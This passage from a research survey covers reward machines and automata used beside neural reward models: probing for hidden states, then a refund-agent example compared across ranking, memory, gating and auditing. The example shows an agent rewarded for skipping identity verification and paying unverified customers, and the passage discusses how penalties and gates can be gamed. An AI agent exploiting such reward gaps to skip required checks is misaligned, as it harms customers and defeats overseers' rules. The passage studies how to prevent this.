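The networks were large enough to represent the hidden states, since they learned to do so when trained to predict those states directly. Of the 106 agents in this test that failed to learn the hidden states, most earned low reward and only two reached 85% of the best possible reward.

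Many practical workflows may be easier to learn than permutation automata. Allchin extracted automata from seven real process logs, including records of loans, medical care and building permits. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. But these automata were rough approximations of the workflows, and five had only two states.

Giving the network information about the state helped most on harder tasks. When the task was to track the remainder after dividing a binary number by 3, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.94 of the best possible reward. For division by 11, it reached only 0.46. Training the network to also predict the true state raised this to about 0.89. This supports using a reward machine as memory, because the machine would supply the state at every step.

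#### The test with language models

Allchin also ran a preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models. The agent saw each step as text from a tool and had to choose a symbol without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how well the models' internal activity revealed the correct remainder after training to predict it. The range covers four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Divisor | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
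|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.23–0.25 |
| 5 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.17–0.19 |
| 7 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.13–0.17 |

Recovery fell sharply as tasks got longer, and larger models did no better at 24 steps. Each result comes from one training run, so more training might improve it. The models are also much weaker than current ones. An agent that can write notes or call a counting tool doesn't need to keep the whole state in its internal activity.

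Memory alone is not enough for good performance, either. Five of six reinforcement learning runs on an eight-step task reached at least 0.95 of the best possible reward and then got much worse. The probe could still read the state in saved copies of two agents that had come to earn less reward than random play.

### Four roles in the refund example

Suppose a shop trains its refund agent with a neural model that scores helpfulness. Because customers prefer less trouble, the model gives 0.2 per step to an agent that asks for identification and 0.5 per step to one that refunds without asking. Over five steps, skipping the check adds 1.5 to the agent's reward. If the shop subtracts 1 for skipping it, the agent still gains 0.5.

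| | Verifies first | Skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness over five steps | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Penalty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Summed reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reward with a gate | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row uses a four-state machine as a gate. The machine starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" when the check succeeds. Payment then leads to "paid", but payment from "unverified" leads to "violation". If an attempt ends in "violation", its whole reward becomes zero. A larger penalty would also work, but it would have to exceed the largest possible gain in helpfulness, which grows with the length of the attempt.

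The gate has to give an attempt that breaks the rule a lower total reward than any compliant attempt. If it removed only the rewards after the violation, an agent that paid without verification on the last step could keep 2.0 from the first four steps, more than the compliant agent's 1.0. Setting the total to zero also fails if the neural model gives negative scores. A compliant agent that refuses an unverified customer might score −0.1 per step, or −0.5 in total, less than the agent that broke the rule.

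Gating is one of four roles that an automaton could have beside the neural model:

| Role | What the automaton does for the refund agent | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking trajectories | prefers attempts with verification, and the neural model learns from these preferences | RLAF in gridworlds and small simulations, not with language-model agents |
| Supplying memory | tells the agent and the neural model whether the customer is verified | reward machines and RLAF in reinforcement learning; MENTOR's reminders to language-model agents |
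| Gating | blocks payment before verification, or cancels the reward for it | MENTOR and AgentLTL blocked tool calls; neither cancelled a neural model's score |
| Auditing | finds violations in the logs afterwards | AgentLTL scored attempts by seven models |

Ranking gives the weakest protection. With a margin of 1, RLAF would train the neural model until it scored verified attempts at least 1 higher than the others. But the model might still misjudge an unfamiliar conversation, and people's comparisons of helpfulness could push its scores in the opposite direction.

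The automaton's memory is useful when the customer was verified much earlier in the conversation, because the neural model doesn't have to find the check in the text. A neural score can also provide reward between events, as does the progress reward that Parac and Ardon add to RM-VLM. But knowing that a customer is unverified doesn't stop an agent from paying if paying still earns a higher reward.

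Blocking the payment is the most direct protection, because it also works after training and does not depend on the size of any reward. Cancelling the reward teaches the agent to verify first, but it affects only what the agent learns, so a trained agent could still break the rule in a new situation. AgentLTL's training reward is a sum of terms, and breaking a rule does not cancel the rest. Breaking a rule with a tenth of the total weight lowers the reward by only 0.05, while a correct answer can add as much as 0.25.

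An audit cannot prevent a violation, but it works with any agent that keeps a log. If its results stay out of the reward, training also gives the agent no incentive to exploit gaps in the rules. In Elkoussy and Perez's audit, every model did worst at putting the whole sequence of calls in the right order. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) proposes a more detailed record that marks each part of a rule as true, false or still open. The record could show, for example, that an agent has verified the customer but not yet paid. The paper also suggests using the record for exploration and reward design, but reports no extensive experiments. Like other formal checks, these audits cannot find a rule that nobody wrote down.

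None of these systems learned its rules from people's pairwise preferences, but tool calls might make such learning easier. StateForge's environments have about 51 tools on average. If REMAP treated each tool as one possible input, a four-state machine for the refund rule would need at least 4 × 51 = 204 comparisons, which would take 17 minutes at five seconds each. The real number would probably be higher, and the person would have to compare lists of tool calls without making mistakes. Treating each tool as one input also ignores the arguments in each call, so the machine could not check whether the agent had verified the same customer it paid.
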